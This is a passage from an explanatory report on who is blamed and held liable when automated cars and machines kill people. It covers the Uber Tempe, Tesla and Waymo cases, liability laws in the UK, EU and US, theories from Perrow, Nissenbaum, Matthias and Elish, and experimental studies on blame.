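Prosecutors had a harder task in proving that Vasquez's inattention caused Herzberg's death. The NTSB had said only that an attentive operator would "likely" have made a difference, which may not be enough for a criminal conviction. Vasquez had told police that Herzberg "came out of nowhere", according to NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* (2023), an Associated Press report. That could mean that Herzberg was hard to see or that Vasquez wasn't looking.

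Vasquez pleaded guilty to endangerment on July 28, 2023, without going to trial, and Judge David Garbarino sentenced her to three years of supervised probation. Endangerment means recklessly exposing someone to a substantial risk of imminent death or injury. Recklessness is normally worse than negligence because a reckless person knows about the risk and ignores it. But endangerment does not require proof that the defendant caused a death, so Vasquez's plea was not an admission of homicide.

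According to the Associated Press, prosecutor Tiffany Brady argued at the hearing that Vasquez's only job was to watch the road. Defence lawyer Albert Morrison said Uber should share the blame because it had put her in the car without a second employee, and he asked for six months of unsupervised probation.

Both arguments are persuasive and compatible. Uber made a death more likely by removing the second operator, but Vasquez still chose to stream a show. Another party's negligence is not usually a defence to a criminal charge, because two parties can cause the same death. It can still be a good reason for a lighter sentence.

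The Maricopa County Superior Court's *Sentencing Order* (2023) left open whether the offence was a felony or a misdemeanour. Until a judge decided, the law would treat it as a misdemeanour for most purposes but as a felony for some, including the defendant's right to own a gun and any later sentencing. The order also required her to pay restitution for the victims' economic losses, but left the amount open for a year.

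Transport Topics' *Backup Driver in Autonomous Uber Death Pleads Guilty* called the Uber crash the first fatal collision involving "a fully autonomous car". But there would have been little reason to prosecute the backup driver, whose job was to watch the car, if it had been fully autonomous.

### Criminal charges after a Tesla crash in Gardena

Tesla sells its cars to the public, so the person behind the wheel is usually a customer rather than an employee. Its Autopilot system steers and controls speed, but the driver has to supervise it.

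In December 2019 a Tesla Model S on Autopilot left a freeway in Gardena, California, ran a red light and hit another car, killing the two people inside. Prosecutors charged the driver, Kevin Aziz Riad, with two counts of vehicular manslaughter but did not charge Tesla.

When Fortune (2022) reported on the case, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road-safety regulator, said that no car on sale could drive itself and that all state laws held human drivers responsible for operating their vehicles. This was a reasonable description of the cars people could buy, but not of the driverless taxis that Waymo, owned by Google's parent Alphabet, was already running near Phoenix.

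Aziz Riad pleaded no contest in 2023, accepting a conviction without admitting guilt. He received probation and had to pay $23,000 in restitution. As in Tempe, prosecutors charged only the human driver and the case ended without a trial, so no jury considered whether the system had made inattention more likely.

Aziz Riad had less excuse than Vasquez in one respect, because he chose to drive the car, whereas Vasquez's job required hours of monitoring. But Vasquez was trained for the task and knew the car was experimental, while an ordinary customer might sincerely believe that a system called "Autopilot" needs less attention than it does.

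### How the Benavides jury divided the fault

A civil jury in Miami considered both the driver and the manufacturer. On April 25, 2019, George McGee was driving a Model S in Key Largo, Florida, with Autopilot on. He dropped his phone and bent down to look for it while the car went through an intersection at about 62 mph. It hit a parked SUV and the two people standing beside it. Naibel Benavides Leon died, and Dillon Angulo survived with serious injuries.

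The plaintiffs argued that Tesla should have restricted Autopilot to the roads it was designed for and done more to keep drivers attentive. Tesla blamed McGee, who was overriding the automatic speed control by pressing the accelerator. In August 2025 the jury found Tesla 33% responsible and McGee 67%.

According to Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026), the compensatory damages were $19.5 million for the Benavides estate and $23.1 million for Angulo. These figures cover only Tesla's 33% share, so the full losses were about $59 million and $70 million.

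| Millions of dollars | Benavides estate | Angulo | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full compensatory damages | 59.0 | 70.0 | 129.0 |
| Tesla's share (33%) | 19.5 | 23.1 | 42.6 |
| McGee's share (67%) | 39.5 | 46.9 | 86.4 |
| Punitive damages against Tesla | | | 200.0 |
| Total owed by Tesla | | | 242.6 |

Florida generally makes each party pay only for its own share of the fault. Under Michigan's 1980s rule, Tesla would have owed the full $129 million in compensation. McGee had settled separately with the plaintiffs, but few drivers could pay anything close to an $86 million share. Without the punitive damages, the plaintiffs would probably not have received most of the compensation the jury thought they deserved.

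More than four fifths of the award is therefore punishment, and most criticism of the verdict concerns that part. Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026) argues that Tesla did nothing reprehensible and that the jury found the driver "primarily responsible". The second point is weak because punitive damages depend on how badly a company behaved, not on its share of the blame for one crash. A company could knowingly sell a dangerous product and still deserve only a third of the blame for a crash if the driver was extremely careless. The argument that Tesla's conduct wasn't bad enough to punish is more serious and depends on the trial evidence.

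Judge Beth Bloom upheld the verdict in February 2026, writing that the evidence "more than supported" it. Tesla appealed to the federal appeals court for the Eleventh Circuit. Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict* reports that the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia sided with Tesla. They want the court to throw out the judgment, or at least limit punitive damages to three times compensatory damages.

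The effect of that limit depends on whether the court counts only Tesla's share of the compensatory damages or the full $129 million. Three times Tesla's share is about $128 million, which would reduce Tesla's total bill to about $170 million. Three times the full amount is $387 million, so the $200 million award would be within the limit.

Business groups led by the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026) objected more broadly that the verdict would create a duty to install safety features that are not standard in the industry. Their concern about predictability is reasonable, since carmakers need some idea of what the law requires. But if following the industry standard were always enough, no manufacturer would be liable for a danger that its competitors also ignored. The Chamber listed the appeal as pending in the summer of 2026, and the court does not appear to have ruled by early December.

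Teslas have continued to kill people while their automated features were reportedly in use. In June 2026 one crashed into a house near Houston at high speed and killed a 76-year-old woman inside, and NHTSA opened a special investigation, according to Condon (2026). On October 22 a Tesla struck and killed a 71-year-old pedestrian on a highway in Vallejo, California. *Elderly Man Killed By Tesla In Self-Driving Mode on I-80 In Vallejo* (Barmann, 2026) reported the same day that the car had been in "Full Self-Driving" mode, a more capable Tesla system that also requires supervision. Early reports like these are a poor basis for dividing blame because investigators still have to confirm whether the system was on and what the driver was doing.

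### Arizona's rules and the replies to the NTSB

Governor Doug Ducey suspended Uber's testing in Arizona on March 26, 2018, eight days after Herzberg's death. The suspension was the clearest official consequence of the crash, and it came long before any investigator had finished work. Uber soon closed its testing programme in the state, as Fortune (2019) reported.

Arizona's main rule about who is responsible for a driverless car was older than the crash that killed Herzberg. On March 1, 2018, Ducey signed an executive order that allowed cars to drive with nobody inside if the company stated that they could obey traffic law and reach a safe state after a failure. Under the order, the police could cite the company when its car broke a traffic law. The provisions on driverless cars would not have applied to Uber's car, because Vasquez was in the driver's seat. The legislature put much of the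 order into a statute in 2021.

The NTSB asked Arizona to make developers apply before testing and submit a safety plan that dealt with inattentive operators. It also asked NHTSA to make developers' safety assessments compulsory and to evaluate them. Neither had done so by early 2025. Arizona's statute relies largely on companies' own statements, and in January 2025 NHTSA proposed a voluntary national programme for automated vehicles. The board can only make recommendations, and its investigation of the Tempe crash seems to have changed little on these points.

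### The federal crash-reporting order

In June 2021 NHTSA ordered manufacturers and operators to report crashes involving automated driving systems or driver-assistance systems such as Autopilot. They had to report the most serious crashes within a day. A report is required if the system was in use at any time in the 30 seconds before the crash, so a company cannot leave out a crash because the system switched off just before impact.

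The order requires companies to hand over information that a regulator might otherwise learn from the news, but it does not determine who is at fault. Congress took a similar approach when it extended reporting duties to hospitals after the Therac-25 accidents. Herzberg's death would have qualified for a report, but the order came three years later and also covers driver assistance. This suggests that crashes involving ordinary customers' cars influenced NHTSA at least as much as the Tempe crash did.

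A 2025 amendment extended the one-day reporting deadline to five days and removed the duty to report some less serious driver-assistance crashes. NHTSA (2026) opened a defect investigation of Waymo after one of its cars struck a child near an elementary school on January 23, 2026. Waymo told the regulator the same day and, under the new deadline, filed the required report on January 28. The extra days probably matter little to a regulator looking for patterns. Losing reports of less serious crashes could matter more, because those crashes may reveal a fault before it kills anyone.

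The order also does not require companies to report how many miles their cars drive, so crash counts alone cannot show whether one system is safer than another. *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), from IIHS, an American institute funded by insurers, found that Waymo's cars had 68% fewer crashes per mile than human drivers in four cities. It also said that federal monitoring of automated vehicles needed improvement.

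### Britain's immunity for the person in the driver's seat

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 addresses the problem that Vasquez's case raised. While an approved self-driving car is driving itself, the person in the driver's seat, called the "user-in-charge", is generally immune from prosecution for how it drives. They are still responsible for matters such as insurance and the car's condition, and they lose the immunity if they fail to take over in time when the car signals them to.

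The company that gets a car approved, the "authorised self-driving entity", answers to a regulator for how the car drives. The regulator can fine the company or withdraw the approval. Withholding safety information or giving false information can be a crime, with heavier penalties if somebody dies. The government plans to bring the full system into force in 2027.

The immunity would not have helped Vasquez, because it covers only cars that the government has approved as able to drive themselves safely without a person watching the road, and Uber's test car needed constant watching. Aziz Riad and McGee would also have remained responsible, because Autopilot needs supervision. The Act leaves people who must supervise an imperfect system in roughly the same position as before.

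Drawing the line there is defensible, because a safety operator is the last safeguard in a test and would have less reason to stay alert with complete immunity. But it leaves the people most likely to become complacent open to prosecution. The answer may be to hold the developer to a higher standard as well, for example by requiring it to monitor its operators.

Herzberg's death in Tempe may have influenced the contents of the Act, but it did not prompt Britain to begin writing the law. The Law Commission of England and Wales and its Scottish counterpart, whose review led to the Act, discussed her death in their work. The government had announced that review on March 6, 2018, twelve days before the crash.

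### The EU's new product liability law

The European Union's new Product Liability Directive covers products that go on the market after December 9, 2026. It makes a manufacturer liable for harm from a defective product even if the manufacturer was not negligent, and it expressly counts software as a product. That classification worked against Holbrook's family in Michigan, but in Europe it lets victims claim against software makers on the same terms.

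The directive also addresses the problem that defeated Payne's estate, which could not show what was wrong with the robot. A European court can order a company to disclose evidence, and can presume that a product was defective if the company refuses. It can also presume a defect, or a link between the defect and the harm, when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant has shown that the defect or link is likely. The company can then try to rebut the presumption.

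Under the directive, a manufacturer remains fully liable to the victim even if a third party contributed to the harm. If a court applied the directive to the facts of the Benavides case and found the car defective, Tesla would owe the full compensation and could then try to recover part of it from the driver. The victim's own carelessness can still reduce the award, which would matter for a pedestrian like Herzberg.

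This law covers products in general, from medical devices to phone apps, and does not mention Tempe. The EU would almost certainly have had to update its rules for software anyway, since the previous directive dated from 1985.

### Deaths involving cars with nobody at the wheel

No clear case has yet arisen under these laws of a driverless car killing somebody through its own error. In August 2026, Westword's *Self-driving Waymo involved in crash in Denver, police say not at fault* counted three fatal collisions involving Waymo's cars, and nobody had held Waymo responsible for any of them.

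In January 2025, a speeding vehicle in San Francisco hit a line of cars waiting at a traffic light, including an empty Waymo. A passenger in another car and a dog died. Shaban, an investigative reporter for NBC Bay Area, said federal records showed it was the first fatal US collision involving a car with no one in the driver's seat. The Waymo was only waiting in line, so the collision had little to do with automated driving.

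In September 2025 a motorcyclist in Tempe ran into the back of a Waymo that was slowing for a pedestrian, and fell into the next lane. Another car then hit the motorcyclist and drove away, as Boing Boing (2025) reported from local coverage. Waymo's filing under the federal reporting order, which Platform Aeronaut's *NHTSA SGO crash report* reproduces, matches this account. But Waymo was the source of both, so the filing does not independently confirm the news report.

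The most recent of the three deaths followed a collision in Dallas on August 7, 2026. An SUV hit a man crossing a street away from a crosswalk and threw him about 30 feet into the opposite lane, where he struck the side of an empty Waymo. He died in hospital. The titles of two local reports give the Waymo quite different roles: FOX 4's *Pedestrian struck by 2 vehicles, including Waymo* and CBS News' *Man dies after being hit by car, causing him to hit Waymo* (2026).

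Alvarez (2026) reports in *Waymo involved in a fatal accident in Dallas (not at fault)* that, by Waymo's account, its car was going 24 mph when it detected the man about 150 feet away, on the far side of the road. The car slowed in case he crossed into its lane, and was going about 5 mph when he hit it. Uber's car in Tempe had failed to slow this way for Herzberg, who was also crossing away from a crosswalk.

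The Dallas police said that nobody was at fault. They probably meant that they saw no grounds for charging anyone, not that everyone had behaved properly, because the SUV was going about 35 mph in a 30 mph zone. Brad Ideas' *Waymo Fatality Likely Not-At-Fault*, a blog post by Brad Templeton, who once worked on the Google project that became Waymo, notes that speeding by this much is common in Texas. That may explain why the police overlooked it, but the SUV still had about 36% more kinetic energy than it would have had at the limit.

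In San Francisco in 2023, a car driven by a person hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise taxi, which dragged her. She survived. Alvarez reports Templeton's view that Cruise was not at fault for the initial collision, but that its handling of the aftermath and dealings with regulators contributed to its shutdown.

The January 2026 crash in which a Waymo struck a child gives a better idea of how officials may respond when a driverless car hits somebody directly. The child had only minor injuries, but NHTSA opened an investigation covering an estimated 3,067 vehicles with the same driving system. The car had no safety operator whose attention NHTSA could examine, so the agency directed its questions to Waymo.

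## Theories and experiments on who gets blamed

Most of the machines in the earlier cases had a worker, an operator or a driver close by, unlike the Waymo that struck a child in January 2026. The sociologist Charles Perrow and the anthropologist Madeleine Elish expect such people to be blamed more than they deserve. The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum worried that nobody would accept blame, and Andreas Matthias argued that nobody could fairly be blamed for what some machines do. Psychologists have since tested how ordinary people divide blame between humans and machines, and their results seem to conflict.

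### Perrow on operator error

On March 28, 1979, two months after Robert Williams died, a reactor at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania partly melted down. A relief valve had stuck open and cooling water was draining out, but a control room indicator suggested the valve was closed. The indicator showed only that the valve had received a signal to close. The operators thought the system held too much water and cut back the emergency supply.

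Perrow called this a "normal accident", meaning one that is bound to happen eventually, though not necessarily often. His 1984 book *Normal Accidents* developed the idea for systems with two features, according to the extracts in *normal accidents, Charles Perrow, 1999* (2022). Interactive complexity means that failures in different parts can combine in ways the designers never considered. Tight coupling means that events happen so fast, and with so little slack, that a failure spreads before anyone can isolate it. Together they allow several small faults to defeat the safety devices and mislead the operators. *High reliability organizations* (2019) quotes the book's conclusion about Three Mile Island: "The system caused the accident, not the operators."

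Perrow's *Normal Accident at Three Mile Island* (1981) attributes the blaming of operators partly to hindsight. Many decisions become errors only once investigators know how the accident unfolded, and an operator who prevents an accident by breaking a procedure gets no credit because nobody investigates. Operators at an Ohio plant had cut back the cooling water in a similar incident in 1977, and some experts at Babcock and Wilcox, which built both reactors, feared the consequences of telling operators not to do this. After Three Mile Island, the company issued new instructions. These proved dangerous when another plant followed them a few months later, and the revised version was closer to the old advice.

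The other reason is self-interest. A company's first choice is to call an accident a freak event, for which nobody is liable. Its second is to blame a single problem it can correct, such as a broken part or a careless operator. Admitting that the whole design makes accidents inevitable would be far more expensive. Two months after the meltdown, Babcock and Wilcox said that one valve had failed and that the operators had not followed correct procedures.

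Perrow's encyclopedia entry on the theory, *Accidents, Normal*, adds that if the operators are at fault, a company needs only new or better-trained operators. Blame therefore tends to start with them, and reaches managers and designers only when an investigation is thorough. At Three Mile Island, a presidential commission blamed almost everyone, but the operators most. Consultants to the nuclear regulator traced the operators' mistakes to poor equipment design, displays, procedures and training. The two groups probably disagreed about the same actions because the consultants were more willing to look for earlier causes.

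Most critics have attacked Perrow's theory of accidents rather than these remarks about blame. Hopkins, in *The limits of normal accident theory*, objects that the theory covers very few accidents, has poorly defined terms and is of little use for policy. *Is the Normal Accidents perspective falsifiable?* points out that a long safety record cannot disprove the theory, because an accident may still happen, and that an analyst can choose whether a given accident counts as a normal accident by changing where the boundaries of the "system" are drawn.

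Perrow writes in his entry that the Challenger, Bhopal, Chernobyl and Exxon Valdez disasters were not normal accidents, because designers, managers and workers had made large, avoidable mistakes. These exclusions partly answer the charge that nothing could count against the theory, but they support Hopkins's complaint that it covers few accidents.

Dulac, Marais and Leveson argue in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (2011) that Perrow was too pessimistic. They say he considered only one way to make a system safer, adding backup parts, and correctly saw that backups add complexity. But engineers can also remove a hazard, simplify a design or limit the damage. A ship can carry lifeboats, for example, without anyone predicting every way it could sink. The Therac-20's independent circuits likewise stopped the beam even though nobody had foreseen the programming mistake.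 Perrow's entry does list redesign as an alternative to abandoning a dangerous system, so the disagreement is narrower than it first looks.

Perrow's account of who gets blamed for accidents could be right even if his account of why they happen is wrong. The entry classes most manufacturing accidents as preventable failures of single components, which would cover most of the robot deaths. Wanda Holbrook's death, in which several small problems combined, may be an exception. But the warning about investigators with something to lose applies very well to the companies' joint report on Michael Payne's death.

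### Nissenbaum on why nobody answers

In 1996 Nissenbaum warned that computers were making it easier for people to avoid answering for harm. She used the philosopher Joel Feinberg's definition of blame, in which a person is to blame for a harm if they caused it by doing something faulty. An accountable person steps forward and answers for the harm. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (Cooper, Laufer and colleagues, 2022), which Nissenbaum co-wrote, restates the four barriers to accountability. The last column applies them to the Therac-25.

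| Barrier | What it makes harder to see | In the Therac-25 accidents |
|---|---|---|
| Many hands | Who caused the harm | A programmer, managers, hospitals and regulators all played some part |
| "Bugs" | That a mistake in a program can be somebody's fault | Early accounts stopped at the software error |
| The computer as scapegoat | That people are responsible, not the machine | A headline spoke of a "Computer Mistake" |
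| Ownership without liability | That whoever owns and sells software should answer for it | A poor fit, since patients sued AECL and it settled |

If Nissenbaum is right, people will often blame the computer or no one at all. The excuse about bugs is the most tempting of the four because it is partly true. Complex programs always contain mistakes, but Leveson and Turner saw that as a reason to keep hardware protection.

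One objection is that courts and inquiries routinely divide responsibility among many parties, and that tribunals in many countries have done so for disasters with very tangled causes (IEEE Technology and Society Magazine, 2017). The jury in the Benavides case assigned percentages of responsibility to Tesla and the driver.

But the magazine's claim covers only practical and legal responsibility. It leaves open the question of moral responsibility, where Nissenbaum's worry is strongest. Families received money through the settlements with Litton and AECL, but few people had to explain what they had done.

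Cooper and colleagues suggest separating the two with an idea from the political scientist Mark Bovens. He treats accountability as a relationship between someone who must explain their conduct and a "forum" that can question and judge them and may be able to punish them. The party that has to answer need not have caused the harm directly, and may be chosen for its money, its position or its ability to explain what happened. Uber explained itself much more fully to the NTSB, a forum that could not punish it, than to any court.

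### Matthias on machines that learn

Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, starts from the principle that people are responsible only for what they can control, which requires knowing the relevant facts and being able to choose what to do. The operator of an ordinary machine is therefore responsible for what happens when it works as its manufacturer specified, and the manufacturer is responsible when it doesn't. Someone who burns down their house with an ordinary candle is responsible for the fire, but if the candle explodes, its maker is responsible.

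Machines that go on learning after they are sold do not fit this rule. Matthias imagines a set of lifts in an office tower that learn by trial and error where people will want them. One day they leave an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, and the missed meeting costs a lot of money. The people in the building did not control what the lifts learned. The manufacturer could not have predicted it, because it depended on that building's traffic, and could not have removed such errors in advance, because the lifts learn by making them.

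Matthias concludes that society must either give up such machines, which seems unrealistic, or accept that nobody can justly be blamed for some of the harm they do. Society already accepts this for some accidents and spreads the cost through taxes and insurance. People may well blame somebody anyway, which Matthias thinks would be unjust.

The main difficulty is that a manufacturer can be unable to predict a particular error and still know that errors will happen. It can then be at fault for selling the machine or for failing to limit what the machine can do. Matthias concedes in a footnote that a lift maker might be responsible for selling its product without a proper warning, but calls this a separate point and adds that a safer system may not exist. That answer is reasonable when the harm is a missed meeting but much weaker when it is a death, because a manufacturer can let software learn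 where a lift should wait and still fit a brake that stops the lift from falling.

Matthias also mostly treats moral and legal responsibility together, although a court can make a company pay compensation without finding that it deserves blame. The EU's new product liability rules allow this for defective software. They narrow the responsibility gap for victims seeking compensation, but they don't help establish whether a person did wrong.

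None of the older deaths really tests the theory, because Litton's carts, the factory robots and the Therac-25 all followed fixed programs and did not learn. The worst failings of Uber's car, such as discarding Elaine Herzberg's earlier positions and pausing before braking, came from its developers' design choices, not from anything it had learned by driving.

The Williams case suggests that the rule for ordinary machines is too simple. If the cart that killed Williams was working exactly as Litton had specified, the rule would hold whoever was operating it responsible, but the jury blamed Litton. A manufacturer can also be negligent in what it specifies, and a buyer who follows the manual may have no way of knowing.

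### Elish on the moral crumple zone

A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) argues that in highly automated systems, the nearest human can absorb the blame, which protects the technology's reputation. This can happen without anyone intending it, through how engineers divide the work, how regulators certify the machine and how reporters tell the story.

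Elish's main examples are Three Mile Island and Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people on board. Ice had blocked the sensors that measure airspeed, so the autopilot disconnected, leaving the pilots in control. One of them pulled the nose up, which put the aircraft into a stall. The angle became so extreme that the computer treated the reading as invalid and the stall warning stopped. When a pilot correctly lowered the nose, the reading became valid again and the warning came back. The French investigators listed the aircraft's feedback and the crew's training among the causes, but American news coverage emphasised the pilots.

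American certification rules contribute to pilots being blamed. They treat an autopilot as working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified amount of time to take over. Even if the handover then causes an accident, the autopilot has met its standard, so the failure is assigned to the pilot.

The same paper complicates Green's account, which traced the "probable cause" convention to the aviation official Jerome Lederer. Elish cites a 1974 article in which Lederer objected that "pilot error" does not explain why an accident happened, and asked for categories such as error induced by an aircraft's design. Even if the convention began with Lederer, that does not show he thought it explained much.

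Elish acknowledges that operators don't always take the blame, and offers the Therac-25 as a counterexample. Its operators mostly escaped blame, and Elish suggests two reasons. They had almost no way of knowing anything was wrong, and the accidents became public slowly, after suspicion had already settled on the manufacturer. The first reason is convincing. The second depends on a claim that nearly two years passed before the public heard about the overdoses, but the New York Times report that Elish quotes is from June 1986, about a year after the first overdose. A year still left far more time for investigation than reporters had in Tempe.

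Elish wrote about the Tempe crash before the NTSB finished its investigation. The local police chief had said early on that Uber was probably not at fault and had not ruled out charges against Rafaela Vasquez, who was in the driver's seat. Elish expected self-driving cars to create moral crumple zones, and prosecutors later charged Vasquez and not Uber.

A moral crumple zone is supposed to be a person with limited control, but that person need not be innocent. Elish accepts that the operators at Three Mile Island made the accident worse, and objects to accounts that stop there. Vasquez could have put her phone away. When Elish was writing, it still seemed possible that Vasquez had been looking at the car's own screen, but later evidence makes that very unlikely. Even so, Vasquez can have deserved a conviction and still have taken some of the blame that belonged to Uber.

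But to say that somebody received too much blame, one needs to know how much they deserved, and people disagree about that in every one of these cases. An experiment can partly avoid this problem by changing how much control a person had, keeping everything else the same, and measuring whether the blame changes.

### Does the nearest person take the blame?

Perrow and Elish give different reasons for expecting blame to fall on the nearest human. The table compares that expectation with what happened.

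| Case | Who was blamed | Does it fit? |
|---|---|---|
| Williams, 1979 | A jury found Litton negligent | No |
| Die-casting operator, 1984 | NIOSH tentatively named the victim's behaviour | Yes, though its advice was mostly about design |
| Therac-25, 1985–87 | Patients sued AECL, and researchers criticised it most | No |
| Payne, 1994 | The companies' report named his inattention | Yes |
| Herzberg, 2018 | Vasquez was convicted; Uber settled and faced no charges | Yes in the criminal case |
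| Benavides, 2019 | A jury put 67% on the driver and 33% on Tesla | Partly |

The Williams verdict shows that the nearby human does not always take the blame. It is weaker evidence of whom people would have blamed if they had been free to choose, because the exclusive-remedy rule barred a suit against Ford. Families also have a practical reason to sue companies, which can pay. Prosecutors and accident investigators have no such reason, and they more easily focus on what one person did or failed to do.

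Elish writes about operators who survive, or at least about pilots whom reporters can contrast with their passengers, but in the factories the person nearest the machine was usually the one who died. A jury may find it harder to blame a dead father of three than a driver who was streaming a television programme.

### Experiments with one driver or two

Awad, Levine and colleagues (2020) ran the best-known experiments on shared control, in *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes*. Participants read about a car that had killed a pedestrian. The car had a primary driver, who was steering, and a secondary driver, who could take over. Each could be a human or a machine.

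In some versions, the primary driver was on a safe course until the secondary driver wrongly took over and hit the pedestrian, so only the secondary driver had made a mistake. In others, the primary driver was heading for the pedestrian and the secondary driver failed to step in, so both had made mistakes. When only one driver was at fault, participants blamed that driver more, whether it was a human or a machine. When a human and a machine had both made mistakes, participants blamed the machine less.

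The Tempe crash involved two mistakes, as Uber's software failed to recognise Herzberg, and Vasquez failed to take over. The experiments suggest that people hearing about such a crash will blame the car less than its share of the errors would justify. Awad and colleagues worried that juries would therefore be too lenient towards carmakers, and suggested that national regulation might be needed to keep shared-control cars safe.

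Other researchers have found that people judge machines more harshly. In *Blaming automated vehicles in difficult situations*, Franklin, Awad and Lagnado (2021) ran two studies on whether people make allowances when a driving situation is hard. Participants did so for both human drivers and automated vehicles, but they blamed the automated vehicles more, even though some situations might be harder for a machine and others for a person.

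Hong, Wang and Lanz (2020) got a similar result in *Why Is Artificial Intelligence Blamed More?* Their 284 participants read one of eight versions of a crash, in which the driver was an AI or a human and was presented as male or female, and the victim lived or died. People blamed the AI driver more than the human one, and they blamed both kinds of driver more when the victim died. The comparison between AI and human drivers used all 284 participants, so it is more reliable than a comparison between any two versions, which had about 35 readers each if the groups were equal.

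People may also hold machines to different rules. *Sacrifice One For the Good of Many?* (Malle, Scheutz and colleagues, 2015) described a runaway train that would kill several people unless somebody diverted it towards one person. Participants more strongly expected a robot than a human to divert the train, and they blamed the robot more than the human for doing nothing. If people expect a machine to calculate the best outcome, they may not excuse it for hesitating as they would a frightened person.

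### New evidence on drivers who could not have helped

Beckers, Siebert and colleagues (2022) came close to testing Elish's idea directly in *Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes that they cannot reasonably avoid*. They asked people to divide responsibility among the driver, the vehicle and its manufacturer. Participants recognised that automation had made the crash harder for the driver to avoid, but they still held the driver primarily responsible.

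These participants seem to have already known at least something about complacency and slow reactions, and it did not change their answer much. That makes this a stronger result than a finding that people don't understand automation, because it suggests that informing the public probably wouldn't be enough to solve the problem.

Arnestad, Meyers and colleagues (2024) found something similar in *The existence of manual mode increases human blame for AI mistakes*. In their experiments, people blamed a human more for an AI's mistake if the human could in theory have switched to manual control, even when there was no time to do so. The option seemed to make it easier to imagine the human preventing the accident and to see the human as one of its causes. People also preferred having a manual mode, even when it cost more and the AI was more efficient.

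If that holds outside the laboratory, a steering wheel can protect a manufacturer's reputation even when it doesn't make the car safer. Britain's immunity for the person in the driver's seat would also matter more, because without it a jury might blame that person simply for having been able to take over.

The most recent large study, *Public perception and autonomous vehicle liability* (De Freitas, Zhou and colleagues, 2025), points the other way. Its three experiments, with 5,903 participants in total, described accidents in which an automated vehicle was involved but not at fault. Participants noticed the automated vehicle more than they would have noticed an ordinary car in the same position, and were more likely to think about how it might have avoided the crash or reduced the damage. They held its maker more liable than a human driver or the maker of a human-driven car.

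Elish had suggested almost the opposite, that human drivers might be taking the blame for crashes the automated cars helped cause. Google's test cars were often hit from behind between 2015 and 2017, and the official explanation was usually human error. Elish wondered whether the cars had contributed by driving more cautiously than other drivers expected. Both ideas could be true, since police and companies decide who is formally at fault, while the public may still suspect the unusual car.

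### Why the experiments disagree

Much of the conflict disappears once one looks at what each study compared.

| Study | Comparison | Who got more blame |
|---|---|---|
| Awad and colleagues | A human and a machine in the same car, both making mistakes | The human |
| Franklin and colleagues | A human driver in one story, an automated vehicle in another | The machine |
| Hong and colleagues | A human driver in one story, an AI driver in another | The machine |
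| Beckers and colleagues | Driver, vehicle and manufacturer in the same crash | The human |
| Arnestad and colleagues | A human with a manual mode, and a human without one | The human with a manual mode |
| De Freitas and colleagues | An automated vehicle and an ordinary car, neither at fault | The automated vehicle's maker |

People can be harsher on a machine that drives alone than on a human who drives alone, and still blame the human more when the two share a car. Suppose people give a lone machine 80 points of blame out of 100 and a lone human 70. In a shared car, the human might still get 70 while the machine drops to 50, because the human was there to stop it. These invented numbers show how both findings can be right. People seem to blame a machine less when a human supervises it, as Elish would expect.

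The number of mistakes matters for the same reason. The culprit is obvious when there is only one mistake, but when there are two, people have to decide whether it is worse to cause a danger or to fail to stop it, and they appear to answer differently for humans and machines.

The answers a study offers can also change its result. A reader might think the driver deserves 40% of the blame and the company that built the car 60%. If the form lists only "driver" and "car", this reader might assign 60% to the car as a stand-in for the company, and the study would report that people blame machines. Another reader with the same opinion might think it silly to blame an object and assign nearly all the blame to the driver. Adding the company as an option would let both readers record their actual opinion.

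The results also depend on whether the shares of blame must add up to 100%. If they must, participants can blame the company more only by blaming someone else less. Participants who rate each party separately can blame both the driver and the company severely, as many people would in the Tempe case.

Real courts have a version of this problem. The Williams jury could not assign fault to Ford. In the Benavides case, the jury could divide fault between Tesla and George McGee, and then punish Tesla separately. If the jury could have expressed its view of Tesla only through its share of the fault, it might have assigned the company more than 33%.

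### From short stories to juries, inspectors and newspapers

Researchers can give two randomly chosen groups a short written scenario of the same crash, change one fact for one group, and be fairly confident that the fact explains any difference in blame. Real cases don't allow this, since nobody can rerun the Tempe crash with a second employee in the car, or try Litton again with Ford as a defendant. The experiments are therefore good evidence that control and the possibility of stepping in affect people's judgement.

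The experiments are much poorer evidence of what a jury will do. Participants are usually told what went wrong, while jurors may spend weeks hearing the parties argue about it. Jurors also receive legal instructions, talk to each other and know that their verdict has consequences.

The Benavides verdict, the only one that closely resembles the shared-control experiments, gives their findings mixed support. The jury gave McGee about twice as much of the fault as Tesla, a split in the direction Awad and colleagues would predict. But it also ordered Tesla to pay $200 million in punitive damages, which does not look like the lenient treatment they feared. One verdict cannot settle the matter, and the lawyers on each side may have influenced it more than any general tendency to excuse machines.

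Inspectors are even less like the people in these studies. They often examine many similar accidents, so they should rely less on first impressions. But official procedures can also bias the result. In OSHA's lockout study, changing the rules for coding the deaths would probably have altered the results far more than changing how the analysts felt about machines.

The experiments may help explain how readers react to a newspaper story, but not how the story came to be written. On the day of an accident, a reporter depends on whoever is willing to talk, often the police or the company. If the first report describes only what the driver did, readers cannot weigh the software's mistake, and findings about how people judge accidents with two mistakes hardly apply.

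## News reports and the dispute over the first robot death

Newspapers did not report Kenji Urada's death when it happened on July 4, 1981. The circumstances became public only in December, after the Hyogo labour bureau had finished investigating. On December 8 the American news agency UPI called him the first human killed by a robot. The Deseret News, a Utah newspaper, ran UPI's story under the headline "Killer robot: Japanese worker first victim of technological revolution".

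Because of the delay, reporters started from an official account that already included Urada's mistakes. According to an American magazine item from early 1982, he had "violated the robot's turf" by entering an area marked off limits, and had apparently hit the "on" switch. The item repeated a headline about a worker "stabbed to death" by a robot, but described the robot pinning him against another machine. It also wrongly placed the accident at a car factory in Tokyo instead of in Akashi, and didn't mention Kawasaki. The bureau had reportedly criticised the training and the lack of regulation too, but the item mentioned only Urada's mistakes.

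The magazine was more careful than UPI about the record. It called the death the first of its kind "so far as anyone knows".

### How Williams's death became a robot death

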